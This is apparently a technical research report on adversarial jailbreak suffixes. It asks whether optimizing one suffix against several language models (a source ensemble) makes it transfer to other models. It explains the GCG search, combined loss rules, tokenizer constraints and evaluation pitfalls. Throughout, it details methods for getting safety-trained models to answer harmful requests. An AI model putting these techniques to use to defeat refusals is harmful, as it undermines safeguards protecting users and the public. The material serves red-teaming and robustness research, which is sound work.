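# Optimizing One Adversarial Suffix Against Several Language Models, and Whether It Transfers Better

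## Adversarial suffixes, transfer and source ensembles

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that someone appends to a request to make a safety-trained language model answer it instead of refusing. A search program usually builds the suffix one token at a time (a token is a unit of text the model reads, often a piece of a word), keeping the changes that make compliance more probable. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the technique prominent. It introduced a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and reported that suffixes optimized on small, openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see.

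Researchers call a success of that kind transfer. The model whose losses or gradients guide the search is the source model, and the model on which an attacker tries the finished suffix, without optimizing it any further, is the target model. Zou and colleagues optimized their transfer suffixes against two or four source models together, a group known as a source ensemble. A string that works on four models at once should depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them. But their four were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, all fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA models, and they suspected that their better results on GPT models were partly due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs. A target that shares a base model, a model family or training data with a source is a related target, and success on it is weak evidence that a suffix will work on less similar models. The question here is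 whether using more source models, or more varied ones, makes a suffix work on models unlike them.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It is first trained on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further, usually in the two ways that *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate sample answers, and preference optimization makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. If the sample and preferred answers include refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to refuse such requests.

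A refusal is text that training has made probable, and training seems to act mostly on the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their versions without safety training and found that the two differed far more in the first few tokens of an answer than later on. It also found that a model with no safety training produces less harmful text when it is given the opening of a refusal to continue. Suffix attacks rely on the reverse effect, in which an answer that opens with agreement tends to continue that way.

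*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) still attributed this weakness to most current training methods, but it is not inevitable. The training method tested in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the resulting models were also more robust when an attacker supplied the opening words. An agreeable first sentence should therefore help an attacker less against such a model.

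A commercial product may have defenses besides its training. Developers may also filter a model's inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report.

### One step of GCG on one model

GCG needs a number to push down. Zou and colleagues chose a target opening for the answer, a short phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, and measured how improbable the model finds that phrase. If r is the request, s the suffix and t₁ … t_H the tokens of the target opening, the loss is

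$$L(s) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1})$$

The loss covers only the opening of the model's answer. Zou and colleagues could have targeted a complete harmful answer, but many different answers would serve an attacker equally well, and any single one would tie the suffix to one request. They had the opening repeat the request because a search that targets only a first word of agreement may find a suffix that changes the subject, so that the model agrees to something harmless.

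The search starts from a row of placeholder tokens. Testing every token in the vocabulary at every position of the suffix would take far too many runs of the model, so GCG uses gradients to narrow the choice. The gradients estimate how much the loss would change if a given token were placed at a given position. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and swapping one token for another is a jump. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist of swaps. It draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get its true loss, and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It repeats this step, typically hundreds of times. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost identically but chooses one position before it looks for a swap. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix from AutoPrompt worked on 35% of new requests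 and one from GCG on 84%.

Full access to a model does not guarantee a successful attack. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG results for Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark, and the success rates range from 23.7% to 88%, probably in part because the search is random. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran a fairly short search directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and succeeded on 4% of requests. A suffix that fails to transfer may therefore have been weak on its source model too.

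### Why the search and the test use different models

Computing a gradient means running the model backwards, so the attacker must have its parameters. Developers of open-weight models publish these, but closed models offer only a text interface, so GCG cannot run on them. To attack a closed model with GCG, an attacker has to optimize the suffix on an open one and hope it transfers. Angell and colleagues describe this scenario as the central security worry about transfer. The open models are themselves capable, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

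Evaluators have other reasons to favour open models, as targets as well as sources. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, hesitated to draw conclusions from their tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes without announcing it, and because outsiders did not know which filters or hidden instructions were in use. Schwinn and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), left out closed models because providers change or withdraw them without notice and because submitting harmful requests in bulk often led to account suspensions. When a suffix fails on a closed model, the model may have resisted it or a filter may have caught it first. An evaluator can rule out the filter on an open model, but open models are not the ones attackers most want to reach.

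### Universality and transfer

A suffix can generalize in two ways. It is universal if it works on many different requests to the same model, and it transfers if it works on a model it was not optimized against. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call these intra-model and inter-model transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Here, "transfer" always means inter-model transfer.

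Universal suffixes, which work across many requests, are comparatively easy to obtain. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests to a single model, then tried it on 100 new requests to the same model. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Even a suffix optimized on one request often works on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 such suffixes on a small Gemma model and scored each on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60%. All these tests used the model the suffix was optimized on, and a suffix that works on every request to that model could still fail on every other model.

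The term "universal" can mislead because papers use it in different senses. When Meade and colleagues write that suffixes "are not universal", they mean that the suffixes do not transfer reliably between models. Their results support universality across requests, the sense used here, since most of the suffixes they optimized on models trained for safety by fine-tuning alone also worked on new kinds of request.

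### Three things called an ensemble

"Ensemble" causes more trouble still, because it names three different practices, and Zou and colleagues used all three in one set of experiments.

Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix against several source models at once. Meade and colleagues call the set of source models an "ensemble", even when it contains only one model. Zou and colleagues also tried several finished suffixes on each request in turn, counting the request as broken if any of them worked. Their results table uses "ensemble" only for this scoring rule, which is better called any-of-several success. They also joined several finished suffixes end to end into one long string, a method they call concatenation.

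The success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured for one suffix, for several joined into one string, or for any success among several strings. On GPT-3.5, the suffix optimized on four models succeeded on 47.4% of requests, the joined string on 79.6%, and at least one of the available strings on 86.6%. On GPT-4, however, joining lowered the rate from 29.1% to 24.2%. The rate for any success among several can never fall as suffixes are added. If three suffixes each work on 30% of requests, independently of one another, at least one works on about 66%, even though no single suffix has improved. Treating the 86.6% as the benefit of optimizing against several models therefore credits the source ensemble with the effect of extra attempts.

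This report is about source ensembles, which are sets of models used together to optimize a single suffix. The other two practices are relevant only where a study combines them with a source ensemble.

### What counts as a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Ball and colleagues define for a given suffix as the share of test requests that the model answers harmfully. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests, and a study may allow any number of attempts at each. One comparison they examine gave GCG a single answer per request and gave the rival method the best of 392. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a request harmfully on each try, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Zou and colleagues' results have a milder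 version of the problem, since they checked eight answers per request from Google's PaLM-2 but set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer each time.

An evaluation also needs a way to decide whether an answer is harmful, and three automatic methods are common. Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled answers to output a risk score. A language-model judge is a general model given written instructions, for example to check whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

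Scoring methods will disagree about an answer that neither refuses nor helps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. They read 50 of Vicuna-7B's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes, while a judge that requires specific content should not. The methods also don't follow a consistent order from lenient to strict. For an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the language-model judge gave 37%.

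For GCG on Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues report the following rates over 50 requests, alongside the rates for the same requests with no attack.

| Scoring method | With GCG suffix | No attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Classifier | 36% | 4% | 32 points |
| Language-model judge | 34% | 24% | 10 points |

The last column matters most. The suffixes changed the model's behaviour greatly when measured by keyword matching, but according to the language-model judge they only raised the number of requests it answered from 12 to 17 out of 50. Meade and colleagues report only this kind of difference, the rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. Unfortunately, the practice has not spread further.

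Other comparisons show similar gaps. Tan and colleagues' attack success rate on a small Qwen model was 93.3% by keyword matching but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the answers. On a small Llama model, it fell from 68.7% to 39.9%. Switching from one language-model judge to another can change the rate as much. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the rate for one GCG variant on one model ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge, although each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the gap is not due to scoring alone.

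Comparisons with human labels give conflicting evidence about which judge is right. Schwinn and colleagues gathered 6,642 human-labelled answers to attacks and found four widely used judges barely better than chance. Ball and colleagues checked their own judge against people and found 98.65% agreement. The two results may well be compatible, because Schwinn's team labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

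For transfer, the danger is greatest where true success is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take a suffix that truly works on 5% of requests to some distant target, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The reported rate comes out at 14%, and about two thirds of the apparent successes are false. The error rates also differ from one target model to the next, so a suffix can seem to transfer better to one model than to another merely because the judge misreads the first model's answers more often. Comparing a single-source suffix with a source-ensemble suffix on the same target, under the same judge, removes much of this distortion.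 It does not remove all of it, because two suffixes may garble a model's answers in different ways, and the judge may be fooled by one kind of garbling more than the other.

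## How one suffix is optimized against several models

To optimize one suffix against several models, an attacker needs a single number that falls as the suffix improves on any of them. The usual choice is to compute the single-model loss separately for every source model and every training request, and to add up the results. If M is the source ensemble, r₁ … r_J the training requests and s the suffix, the objective is

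$$L(s) = \sum_{m \in M} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{m,j}\, L_m(r_j, s) $$

where L_m(r_j, s) is the GCG loss on model m, the negative log-probability of an opening that agrees to request r_j. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write the objective in this form, with optional weights λ that make some terms count for more than others. Zou and colleagues in effect set every weight to 1. Two models and 25 requests give a sum of 50 terms.

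Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with equal weights the search looks for the suffix that maximizes the probability that every model begins its answer to every request by agreeing. However, raising the probability of such an opening from 0.1% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, even though a model at 1% will almost certainly still refuse. A drop in the total loss is therefore only a rough guide to how many source models the suffix breaks.

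### The 2023 procedure

Zou and colleagues' universal procedure applies GCG to a sum of loss terms. It uses the summed gradients to shortlist token swaps, and the summed true losses to choose among them.

Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues scale each one to length 1. Suppose a swap has a gradient estimate of −8 on model A, whose gradient has length 20, and +1 on model B, whose gradient has length 2. The raw sum is −7, so the swap looks excellent, even though it should make matters worse on B. After scaling, the estimates are −0.4 and +0.5, which sum to +0.1, so the swap no longer looks worth trying. *TREND* (2020), a study of image classifiers, describes "gradient domination", in which one model's unscaled gradient largely determines the average and the attack fails to fool several models at once. Scaling cannot help where the models' gradients point in opposite directions, a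 conflict that researchers have studied mainly in image classifiers.

The scaling affects only the shortlist. The final choice uses the raw losses, so a model with large losses can still determine which swap is chosen.

Zou and colleagues also add the training requests one at a time, starting with a single request and adding the next only when the current suffix works on all those already included. They found this gave better results than starting with every request at once, probably because a suffix that doesn't yet work on any request gives the search little to build on. *Sockpuppetting* nevertheless optimized against all its requests at once to reduce computation.

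Nothing in the procedure has to change when a second model comes in, since a model is just a further set of terms. Zou and colleagues ran it twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B with different random seeds, and once more with Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B added, each time over 25 requests. (Their introduction mentions three source models, but the experiments section describes four.)

### What a joint search gives up

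To see how pooling affects the choice of token, suppose a search against models A and B uses one training request and has three candidate swaps left, which would insert token u, v or w.

| Token | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| v | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| w | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

An attacker who cares only about A picks u, which gives the agreeing opening a probability of 74% on A but only 7% on B. An attacker who minimizes the sum of the two losses picks w, which lowers the probability on A slightly, to 67%, and roughly doubles the probability on B, to 15%. An attacker can also follow a worst-case rule and pick the token for which the higher of its two losses is lowest. That token is v, with 30% on A and 27% on B.

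The joint search trades some success on A for some on B, and how much depends on the rule for combining losses. Choosing w sacrifices very little on A, but B probably still refuses. Choosing v makes the two models about equally likely to comply, though neither is very likely to. The table doesn't include a third model C, so it can't show which token would work best there. An attacker who optimizes jointly to improve transfer is betting that a token with tolerable losses on both A and B is more likely to work on C than u is.

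Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, measured this trade-off on real models, though in a different kind of attack. They planted a string in an AI agent's stored memory and counted how often it forced a preset output once the agent had retrieved it. A string optimized on Qwen2.5-7B alone succeeded on that model 78.4% of the time. When they optimized the string jointly on the 7B and 1.5B versions, its success rate on the 7B model fell to 73.6%, but it now worked 36.8% of the time on the 3B version and 64.2% on the 14B version, where the single-model string had never worked.

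Pairing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, gave worse results. Success on Qwen fell to 70.5%, and success on Mistral fell to 43.2%, from 69.7% with a string made for Mistral alone. The joint string never worked on a Llama model outside the pair. An attacker who only wants to cover a few known models can do so with less effort. Tian and colleagues joined three single-model strings end to end and lost at most 3.4 percentage points on any of the three models. Joint optimization is therefore worthwhile only if it helps on models outside the source ensemble.

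### Sum or worst case

In the toy example, B has the higher loss on every candidate, so the worst-case rule makes the same choice as an attack on B alone. A would affect the choice only if the search reached a suffix on which A had the higher loss. The search can then switch back and forth between models from one step to the next, which is why *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the pure worst-case rule as unstable in practice.

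Their remedy is a range of rules between the two extremes. For K source models with weights w_m that are never negative and add up to 1, the attacker solves

$$\min_{s} \max_{w} \; \sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m L_m(s) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{m=1}^{K} \left(w_m - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The inner maximization shifts weight towards the models with the highest losses, and the penalty term keeps the weights closer to equal. When γ is zero, this is the worst-case rule. As γ grows, it approaches the plain average, which ranks suffixes in the same order as the sum. In the toy example, the choice changes from w to v when γ falls below 5.6.

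Wang and colleagues compared averaging with the min-max rule on four classifiers of handwritten digits, two of them much harder to fool than the others. They counted an altered image as a success only if it fooled all four. When the attack could change every pixel by a small amount, averaging succeeded on 48.17% of images and the min-max rule on 90.16%. With averaging, the two hard classifiers still labeled 41% and 35% of the altered images correctly, and the min-max rule cut these figures to about 7% and 6%. The min-max rule worked nearly as well as averaging on the easy classifiers, whose accuracy stayed below 3%. Its advantage was smaller when the attack could change only a limited number of pixels, where averaging succeeded on 84.03% of images and the min-max rule on 91.97%. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) found a similar benefit on the hardest combination of image model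 and image class, using a search that needs no gradients.

*Strength in Numbers* (2018) found the opposite in attacks on four image classifiers, where minimizing the mean loss worked significantly better than minimizing the maximum. This is probably because the goal was different. The four classifiers pooled their predictions into one answer, so an attacker could change that answer by strongly shifting the predictions of the weaker classifiers, without ever fooling the strongest. Wang and colleagues needed every model to fail, which is what minimizing the maximum loss is designed to achieve.

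Neither goal is transfer, and all three image studies measured success on the models under attack. Their results therefore do not show whether concentrating on the most resistant source model helps a suffix work on a model outside the ensemble. A suffix that breaks the most resistant source may exploit a weakness the models share, but if that source is unusual, the search could instead pick up a weakness specific to it.

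Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) have since applied the worst-case rule to text. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, they attacked merged models, which developers make by combining the parameters of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Their search alternates between improving the suffix and finding the mixture of fine-tuned versions that resists it most. They then tested the suffix on merged models built from other fine-tuned versions of the same base. Across six families of merged models, it succeeded on 61% to 89% of requests. A GCG suffix optimized on an ensemble succeeded on 43.6% for the Llama-2-7B family and between 0.4% and 17.4% for the other five.

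The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case rule. Zhe and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient-guided search with an evolutionary one and optimized their suffix on merged models, while the rival attacks in the main comparison used the original base model. Any of the three changes could account for much of the difference. A clean test would keep the search method and source models fixed and change only how the losses are combined.

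Even a plain sum involves a choice of weights. In the toy example, weighting the loss on B by 1.5 changes the totals for v and w to 3.15 and 3.25, so the sum now favours v as well. The description "the summed loss over four models" is therefore less informative than it seems, because the models' losses may differ greatly in size.

### Why early source ensembles were close relatives

For each position in the suffix, GCG's gradient is a list of numbers, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adding the lists from two models makes sense only if each entry refers to the same token in both, which is true when the models share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The models may differ in everything else, including how they represent each token internally, because the search operates on the tokens.

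The sum has no meaning when the models use different tokenizers. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen has one of 151,643, so the lists differ in length. Discarding the tokens that do not match would remove many of them. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports that 60% of Llama 2's tokens also occur in Qwen's vocabulary, but only 11% of Qwen's occur in Llama 2's. Token positions do not match either, since suffixes that average 20 tokens on Llama 2 average almost 24 on Baichuan2, another open model.

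Vicuna and Guanaco can be used together in one GCG run because both are fine-tuned from LLaMA and kept its tokenizer. In 2023 the easiest way to find several chat models with the same tokenizer was to take several fine-tuned versions of one base model, so for a while, experiments with more source models mostly added relatives of LLaMA rather than more varied models. The target models can use any tokenizer, because a finished suffix is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a prompt, as Zou and colleagues did with the GPT models.

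There are two ways around the limit. Tian and colleagues translate gradients between vocabularies for tokens that correspond to exactly one token in the other vocabulary, and drop the rest. This let them pair Qwen with Mistral. The translated gradient is cruder than a real one, but the method uses it only to propose token swaps and still chooses among them by the models' true losses.

Nurlanov and colleagues optimize the suffix without gradients. Their program makes random changes to the current suffix and computes each source model's loss on every resulting string, using that model's own tokenizer. Each loss is a single number regardless of the model's vocabulary, so the program can add losses from any mixture of models that expose their output probabilities. During the search, the weights in this sum shift towards models that the suffix does not yet break, so the method falls between minimizing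 the plain sum and minimizing only the worst model's loss.

Random changes seem to work nearly as well as gradients on a single model. With the same number of evaluations on Llama 2, the bare version of this search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG, which uses gradients, on 45%, a difference well within the margin of error. Searching without gradients also allows a suffix to be optimized against models from unrelated families, though how this affects transfer has to be tested.

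Nurlanov and colleagues believe that searching across tokenizers finds strings that many tokenizers split the same way, but their evidence is weak. On average, 84.0% of the tokens in a jointly optimized suffix stayed the same from one model's tokenizer to another's, compared with 81.1% in a single-model suffix.

When the models use different tokenizers, the same opening may be five tokens long for one and seven for another, so each model's weight in the total loss depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. Even with a single tokenizer, the search can optimize a list of tokens that changes when it is converted to text and back. The target model then receives a different suffix from the one the search optimized. *Sockpuppetting* gives the example of ".json", which may be one token by itself but two after a space.

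### What each added model costs

The program must run every candidate suffix on every source model with every training request. The number of runs in one step is therefore

$$\text{runs per step} = \text{candidates} \times \text{models} \times \text{requests}$$

Suppose a step tests 100 candidates. It takes 100 runs with one model and one request, and 10,000 runs with four models and 25 requests. Larger models also take longer per run, roughly in proportion to their parameters. Zou and colleagues' four source models had 7, 7, 13 and 13 billion parameters, so a step on all four should take nearly six times as much compute as a step on one 7-billion-parameter model.

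Adding requests one at a time means the early steps take less computation, since they involve few requests. The whole search may not take less, because the suffix must succeed on the current requests before the next one is added, and that can take many extra steps. This is presumably why *Sockpuppetting* could save computation by doing the opposite.

Computing gradients also adds to the computation. Zou and colleagues describe the runs that test candidates as by far the largest part of it, but a later result suggests that this is not always so. Ciosek and colleagues replaced GCG's true gradient with a quick prediction from the model's internal activations and left the rest of the search unchanged. The search finished 1.5 to 3 times as fast with similar success rates, which would be impossible if the gradient took only a small fraction of the time. The gradient's share probably depends on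 how many candidates each step tests. Using the shortcut with an ensemble of source models requires a separate predictor for each model.

Tian and colleagues reduce computation differently when their models share a tokenizer. At each step they take the gradient from only one of the two models, alternating between them, and use both models' losses to choose the swap. They stopped at two source models, reasoning that more would add computation for diminishing improvement. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, goes further and uses the true loss from only one source model. For each of the others, it trains small classifiers to predict how the model would respond, and the search uses those predictions.

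The formula also understates the computation needed for a source model that is hard to attack, because it includes the runs per step but not the number of steps. When Nurlanov and colleagues attacked models one at a time, the first success took an average of 12 steps on Vicuna and 173 on Llama 2. An ensemble that includes a model like Llama 2 will need a long search even if the attack succeeds quickly on the other models.

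All this makes it hard to compare one source model with several fairly. The four-model search uses at least four times as much computation as a one-model search run for the same number of steps. If both get the same computation, the four-model search can take at most a quarter as many steps, and its suffix may be poorly optimized for all four models.

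## Theory: why more source models should help, and under what assumptions

The argument for using more source models rests on an analogy with machine learning. Optimizing a suffix against a sample of models in the hope that it will work on new ones is like fitting a classifier's parameters to a sample of examples in the hope that it will classify new ones correctly. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, drew this comparison for attacks on image classifiers. The models under attack correspond to the training data, the altered image to the parameters, and the unseen models to the test data. On this view, a suffix that works only on its source models is overfitted to them, and adding source models should help for the same reason that adding training data does.

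Lin and colleagues also used the analogy to avoid collecting several models. Dimming an image hardly changes a classifier's loss, so they optimized against several dimmed copies at once and treated each copy as if it went to a separate model. But all the copies go through the same network, so they provide no information about how a differently trained network would respond.

### Why a sample of models can mislead

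Let P be the population of models that the attacker hopes to reach, and m₁ … m_N the source models. The attacker wants a low average loss over P but can compute only the average over the sources:

$$L_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[L_m(s)], \qquad L_E(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{m_i}(s)$$

L_E would be a fair estimate of L_P for a suffix chosen without looking at the source models. But the search keeps a suffix because its L_E is low, and some of that low loss is luck with those N models. The more strings the search can choose from, the more luck can contribute.

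Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, use a standard bound from learning theory to describe this for adversarial patches, which are patterns that hide objects from a detector. If the source models are independent draws from P, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_P(s) \le L_E(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log (1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where c measures how large the attacker's choice is. The bound suits suffixes rather well, because there are finitely many strings of a given length and c can simply be their number. Take as the loss the share of models on which the suffix fails. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can take about 10⁹⁰ forms, so log c is about 207. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the population is at most 10 percentage points above the rate on the sources, the attacker would need about 21,000 independent models. Even an attacker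 who only picks the best of 1,000 strings written in advance would need about 990.

The bound covers the worst case, so real attacks may do far better. It supports the claim that more source models help, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an ensemble of four models.

Huang and colleagues count images and models together as one pool of training data. Doing the same for suffixes would hide an important difference between adding requests and adding models. Zou and colleagues' largest run had 100 loss terms but sampled only four models. Adding requests should make a suffix more universal, but this theory gives no reason to expect it to make up for having few models.

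### How fast the gap should close

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, derive a rate. Their attacker alters an image so that classifiers give it a chosen wrong label. Let x̂ be the altered image that minimizes L_E and x* the one that minimizes L_P. They assume that the N source models are independent draws from one population and that x̂ approaches x* as N grows. Then, for large N,

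$$\sqrt{N}\,(\hat{x} - x^*) \to \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\right), \qquad N\,\big(L_P(\hat{x}) - L_P(x^*)\big) \to \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S \rVert^2$$

Here H is the curvature of L_P at x*, C is the covariance of the individual models' gradients at that point, and S is a normally distributed vector whose spread depends on H and C. The distance from the best possible attack therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and the excess loss shrinks as 1/N.

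The proof starts at x*, where the gradient averaged over the whole population is zero, so any nonzero average over the source models is sampling error. By the central limit theorem, that error shrinks as 1/√N, and dividing it by the curvature gives the distance between the two minima. Near a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/N. Using four times as many models should halve the distance and cut the excess loss to a quarter.

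This holds only once N is large, and the paper's own formula suggests how large. For the cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues put the excess at about D/2N, where D is the number of input dimensions. Their color images have 224 × 224 pixels and so 150,528 values. With 64 source models, their largest ensemble of classifiers, the formula gives an excess loss of about 1,176, although the losses they report lie between 0 and 10. It would take more than 7,500 models to bring the figure down to 10. (The constant is doubtful anyway. It requires C to equal H, which statisticians prove for data drawn from the distribution being fitted, and an attacker who fixes the label does not meet that condition in general.)

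The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at the best attack. An image attacker can change each pixel only slightly, and the best altered image often lies at that limit, where the gradient may not be zero. Liu and colleagues describe the theorems as a sign of convergence, unconnected to their measured success rates, because their classifiers were all trained on the same image collection and are not independent.

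### Transferability error

A second theory drops the independence assumption. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, consider an attacker who wants classifiers to give any wrong label, and who therefore wants a high loss. If z is the altered image that the attacker found and z* the permitted one with the highest L_P, the transferability error is

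$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

The transferability error is never negative, and it is zero when no permitted image would do better than z against the population. Yao and colleagues show that it is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E. Since z does at least as well as z* on the source models, z can do worse on the population only if the source-model results overstate how well z does there, understate how well z* does, or both.

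An attack can have a transferability error of zero and still fail on most models. If no string breaks most models, even a perfect search over unlimited source models will find only a weak attack. Both theories concern the distance to the best attack, so they don't explain why the best attack should work well. Ball and colleagues mention two possible explanations from image research: properties of the training data, and a tendency of different models to rely on the same fragile patterns in it. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) links transfer to models whose individual best attacks lie close together in flat regions of the loss, though its argument assumes that these optima follow a normal distribution.

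#### Vulnerability and diversity

For a squared-error loss, Yao and colleagues split the transferability error into parts. If f(x) is a model's output on the altered image, f̄(x) its average over the population and y the correct label, then

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar{f}(x) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\,(f(x))}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Vulnerability is how wrong the average output is, and diversity is how much the models' outputs differ. Both lower the error, so Yao and colleagues advise attackers to choose strong, diverse source models.

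For suffixes, the diversity term changes sign. Suppose two models both output 0, while two others output −0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs average 0, but the mean squared error against a value of 1 is 1 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second. Disagreement between models therefore helps an attacker who wants errors when 1 is the correct label, but hurts an attacker who wants every model to output 1. A suffix attacker is in the second position, because they want every model to begin its response by agreeing to the request.

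The equation also does not directly justify the advice, because its variance is the spread of the population's reactions to a finished attack, while the advice is about which models to use in making one. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with lengthening an attack, the variance was only about a tenth of the loss, so it mattered little even for images.

#### The upper bound

Their better argument for diversity is an upper bound. If no loss exceeds β, then for any α > 1, with γ = α/(α − 1) and with probability at least 1 − δ,

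$$TE(z) \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

R_N measures how easily an attack can overfit. It is high if, for almost any division of the source models into two groups, some input would fool one group but not the other. For plain feed-forward networks, Yao and colleagues show that the upper bound on R_N falls as 1/√N and rises with the size of the networks' weights. The Hellinger integral H_α measures how far the source models are from independent. It equals 1 if they are independent and is larger otherwise.

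The theory implies that an attacker should use more source models, choose ones that are less dependent on one another, and choose less complex ones if the attack is overfitting. The last step is hard to apply to text because the result about weights covers simple networks, and an attacker who downloads finished chat models cannot easily make them simpler. Shortening the suffix would also limit overfitting, but it might rule out every string that works.

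This bound is also loose. With four independent models, losses no greater than 1, 95% confidence and α = 2, the square-root term alone is 6.5, although the transferability error cannot exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with 171 or more models. When the models are dependent, the bound may never approach zero. Yao and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a core group of models is fixed and the rest vary. The bound still tends to zero if the core grows more slowly than the ensemble, but if the core remains a constant share of the ensemble, part of the bound stays however many models the attacker adds.

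Researchers disagree about whether diversity among the source models helps. Yao and colleagues cite image attacks that transfer better because they reduce the differences between the source models' gradients. The two views are compatible. Varied models make a better sample of the population, but conflicts between their gradients can make a joint attack harder to optimize.

### What four related models are worth

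A simpler calculation shows what dependence costs. Suppose that the source models' losses all have the same variance and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single loss. An average over independent models would have the same variance if their number were

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for repeated answers to one question. The table below applies the formula to two illustrative values of r.

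| Source models | Worth at r = 0.8 | Worth at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| No limit | 1.25 | 5.0 |

Source models with a pairwise correlation of r are never worth more than 1/r independent models, however many are used. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth more than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

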